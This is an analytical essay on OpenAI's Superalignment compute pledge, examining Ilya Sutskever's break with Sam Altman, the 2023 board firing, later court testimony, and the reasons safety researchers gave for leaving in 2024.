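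OpenAI has since committed to buying far more compute than the July 2023 base included. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed agreements to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. These purchases are for future years, so they don't measure what OpenAI has running today, and none of this compute counts towards the original pledge.

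Altman's August 2024 version doesn't specify a base for the 20%, so it would cover the new compute if he meant it literally. In the doubling example, it would require 300 units over four years, fifteen times the smallest total in the table. OpenAI's descriptions of the same pledge could therefore require a large amount of compute or almost none. On the delayed schedule, three quarters of the compute is due between July 2026 and July 2027, so OpenAI could have delivered very little before this summer without missing a deadline.

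## Sutskever's break with Altman and the departures of 2024

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI more than three years before the pledge's period ends, so they could have been reacting to refusals of their team's requests for compute, but not to a missed final deadline. However, Sutskever was already thinking about removing Altman months before OpenAI made the pledge, and of the best-known people who left in 2024, only Leike gave a shortage of compute as a reason.

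### Sutskever's two worries

Hao adapted part of her book for The Atlantic in May 2025, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces several passages. By the summer of 2023, Sutskever believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people, was imminent. He now spent half his time on safety, after previously spending most of it making models more capable. He told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI, because governments would want the technology and OpenAI's scientists would need protection. Two other people told Hao that he often mentioned the bunker.

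He also worried about OpenAI itself. Hao's sources said he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and eroding any chance of sound decisions about safety. Compute for Superalignment does not appear among his grievances in the Atlantic passages or the detailed summary of the book, though either of these complaints could have covered a safety team that was short of chips. In the summary, he describes a company without direction, where people distrusted and undermined each other. He also felt undermined by the rise of Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, and thought Altman was being evasive about it.

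### From the first calls to the firing

According to Hao, Murati approached the board first. In late September 2023 she had coffee in Washington with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of three independent directors. Murati warned her that Altman was pushing OpenAI to release products so fast that something bad could happen. Sutskever then contacted Toner for the first time. At first he only hinted that the board needed better information. When Toner later suggested performance targets and closer oversight, Sutskever objected that Altman would meet any formal target without changing his behavior.

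In late October, Altman complained to Toner about an academic paper she had co-written that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. He also told Sutskever that Tasha McCauley, another independent director, wanted Toner off the board. Sutskever checked with McCauley and found this was untrue. Toner, McCauley and the third independent director, Adam D'Angelo, were soon meeting almost daily. Sutskever stayed out of their main discussions so they could make up their own minds.

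The directors also had their own complaints. Hao mentions Altman's handling of the OpenAI Startup Fund and his failure to tell them about a breach of the rules for reviewing releases. Fortune reported in May 2024 that, according to Toner, all four directors who fired Altman had concluded after years of such behaviour that they could not believe what he told them. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, likewise argues that the board fired Altman for lying to it, and rejects the story that safety advocates plotted his removal.

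Murati's role also makes compute an unlikely cause of the break with Altman. She was Sutskever's main ally inside the company, but Kahn's sources named her among the executives involved in decisions about the Superalignment team's requests for GPUs. If those requests had been central to the quarrel, she would have been an odd person for Sutskever to turn to.

The board fired Altman on 17 November and made Murati interim chief executive. At a company-wide meeting, Sutskever could not or would not explain the decision to employees. As they threatened to leave for Microsoft, he began pleading with the other directors to reconsider. In *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) concluded from Hao's excerpts that Sutskever and Murati had acted too slowly and failed to win over key executives.

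### What Sutskever said under oath

Sutskever has since given his own account twice, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a fellow OpenAI cofounder, brought against the company. Musk's lawyers questioned him on 1 October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of the session. He testified at the trial on 11 May 2026.

Sutskever confirmed the main points of Hao's story. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, in which he accused Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought the right response was "termination". He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. At the trial he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single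 cause" for the firing. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, but not compute.

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", or since about November 2022, about eight months before the pledge. He had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year spent collecting evidence, but in the deposition he said he wrote the memo because the independent directors had asked for supporting material. On either account, the rift began before the pledge, so a broken pledge could have deepened it but not caused it.

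His testimony also suggests that the safety faction was not united. He thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and said he had at one point supported removing her from the board. On the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, but the other directors were much more open to it.

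The memo has weaknesses as evidence because most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people involved. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Jason Kwon's view of a safety review, but never asked Kwon, who later wrote OpenAI's letter to the senators. Sutskever testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

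He would have had that knowledge of Superalignment's compute because he led the team. But the parts of the memo that lawyers discussed in the published testimony concern lying, setting executives against each other and retaliating against Murati. The memo also suggested that directors talk to Bob McGrew, the executive who, according to Kahn, told the team when its requests had failed.

This absence is weak evidence. The published transcript omits most of the deposition, and the lawyers were asking about Altman's removal rather than research budgets. Sutskever also wrote the memo only about four months after OpenAI made the pledge.

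The trial coverage contains no sworn statement of how much compute Superalignment received. The closest testimony came from Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, who acknowledged under cross-examination that developing commercial AI products took computing power, according to Piedmont Exedra. She was speaking about AI development in general. The same report states that she learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would be disbanded, but OpenAI had dissolved the team about six months earlier, so her testimony is a poor guide to its history.

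KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. His case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge.

### Sutskever's absence and the attempt to bring him back

After Altman's return, Sutskever stopped coming to the office. When a lawyer asked why he finally resigned, he said he "had a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company. He founded that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024.

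Hao's account suggests that Sutskever had reasons for leaving besides his new idea. After he resigned, OpenAI was losing the trust of employees, investors and regulators, and its leaders tried to persuade him to return. He was willing to consider it if the company seriously confronted its internal dysfunction. The condition Hao reports was about how OpenAI was run, not how many chips his team would get. Leadership politics ended the effort within a day, but he would hardly have considered returning if the new idea had been his only reason for leaving.

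Sutskever also had reasons to give a mild answer in the deposition. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he still confirmed that he had called Altman a liar, so these interests are not a strong reason to disbelieve him about his departure.

### Who left, and the reasons they gave

| Person | Departure | Reason given |
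|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | February 2024 | Lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AGI approached |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment researcher | April 2024 (dismissed) | OpenAI alleged that he had leaked information, which he disputed |
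| Ilya Sutskever, co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | A new project |
| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Disagreement over priorities, including a shortage of compute |
| John Schulman, cofounder | August 2024 | Wanted to focus on alignment, at Anthropic |

Leike is the only one of the six who gave resources as a reason for leaving. Saunders and Kokotajlo described a loss of trust. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had objected to a memo he sent the board about weak security, and that the supposed leak was a harmless document he had shared for feedback. OpenAI denied dismissing him for raising security concerns. Because he was dismissed, his exit can't count as a protest about compute.

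Among these statements, Schulman's farewell post is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. He had taken over its alignment work after Leike left, and he wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research and that the company's leaders had been committed to investing in it. But he was writing three months after Superalignment ended, and about alignment research in general. OpenAI could have supported his work in the summer of 2024 and still have refused Leike's requests that spring.

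In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. He said people had given up individually rather than walking out together. His estimate shows how much expertise the company had lost, but it covers more than Superalignment and doesn't separate people who wanted more compute from those who had stopped trusting Altman.

Campbell said she left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her do the work she wanted. The company had closed her team and let its members look for other roles there. Murati and McGrew, the two executives Kahn named in connection with the Superalignment team's requests, also left in 2024.

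### The exit agreements

Almost immediately after Leike's posts, reporters revealed that OpenAI could ask departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Hao describes the sum he was prepared to lose as life-changing.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. According to Hao, further reporting suggested that executives knew more about the documents than they had first admitted. At a later staff meeting, Altman conceded that the problem was broader and older than the leadership had said. This shows that the company's first explanation was incomplete, but it doesn't prove that Altman had personally known about the threat.

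OpenAI released most former employees from these promises later in May, but not those whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them. Saunders, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Sutskever and Leike had all left by then. Kahn's article came out before the release, which helps explain why his sources feared for their shares.

A departing researcher who said nothing about compute in those months may have had no complaint, or may have had one and not wanted to risk the money. Silence is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI kept the pledge, and equally weak evidence of a hidden grievance, since many people leave jobs without explaining themselves. Even after the release, former employees could criticise OpenAI in general terms while still having to keep its internal GPU allocations confidential.

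Friendly farewells also reveal little. In his message of 14 May, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and its other leaders. Six months earlier, he had voted to fire Altman for dishonesty. He may have changed his mind, but he did not mention the memo in his farewell.

### Why they left

The best-documented explanation is a loss of trust in Altman that began before the pledge. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao traces it to the split of 2020 and 2021, when Dario Amodei and others left to found Anthropic. Amodei had come to believe that Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear was a danger to humanity, not just ordinary executive scheming. Safety researchers who stayed also saw their work become the basis of commercial products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a safety project and helped make ChatGPT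 possible.

New grievances followed in early 2024. OpenAI gave its safety testers only a short time to evaluate GPT-4o, and one internal memo called the schedule irresponsible. Altman was also trying to raise money for a venture to make AI chips. The staff most worried about catastrophe objected because more chips would speed up the whole industry, a separate concern from how much compute their own team had. When employees confronted him, Altman weighed the risk of acceleration against the chance of miraculous cures, which pushed some of them closer to leaving.

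A broken promise would have added to this distrust. Saunders worked on Superalignment, and if he saw executives refuse the team's requests for compute, he might well have concluded that OpenAI would not act responsibly, even though he didn't mention compute. But the rushed testing, the chip venture or the board crisis could also have led him to that conclusion, and his stated reason doesn't show which of them mattered.

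The team's loss of influence explains the timing of the departures better than the compute pledge does. Kahn's sources said the team's share of compute was far below 20% from the beginning, but the departures in the table all came after the board crisis, when safety staff had less hope of changing the company from inside.

Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks, Schulman followed in August, and Sutskever started his own company. All three kept working on advanced AI or its safety, so they had not lost interest in the problem. Their departures could reflect frustration with OpenAI, better opportunities elsewhere, or both, though Schulman denied being frustrated with its support for alignment.

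Sutskever would probably have left even if OpenAI had delivered every GPU it promised, because his conflict with Altman was older and he had lost his role after Altman's firing. Kokotajlo was not on the Superalignment team. Leike might have stayed longer with enough compute, but the shortage was only one of his complaints. His departure does not make his account of the shortage stronger or weaker evidence about the pledge.
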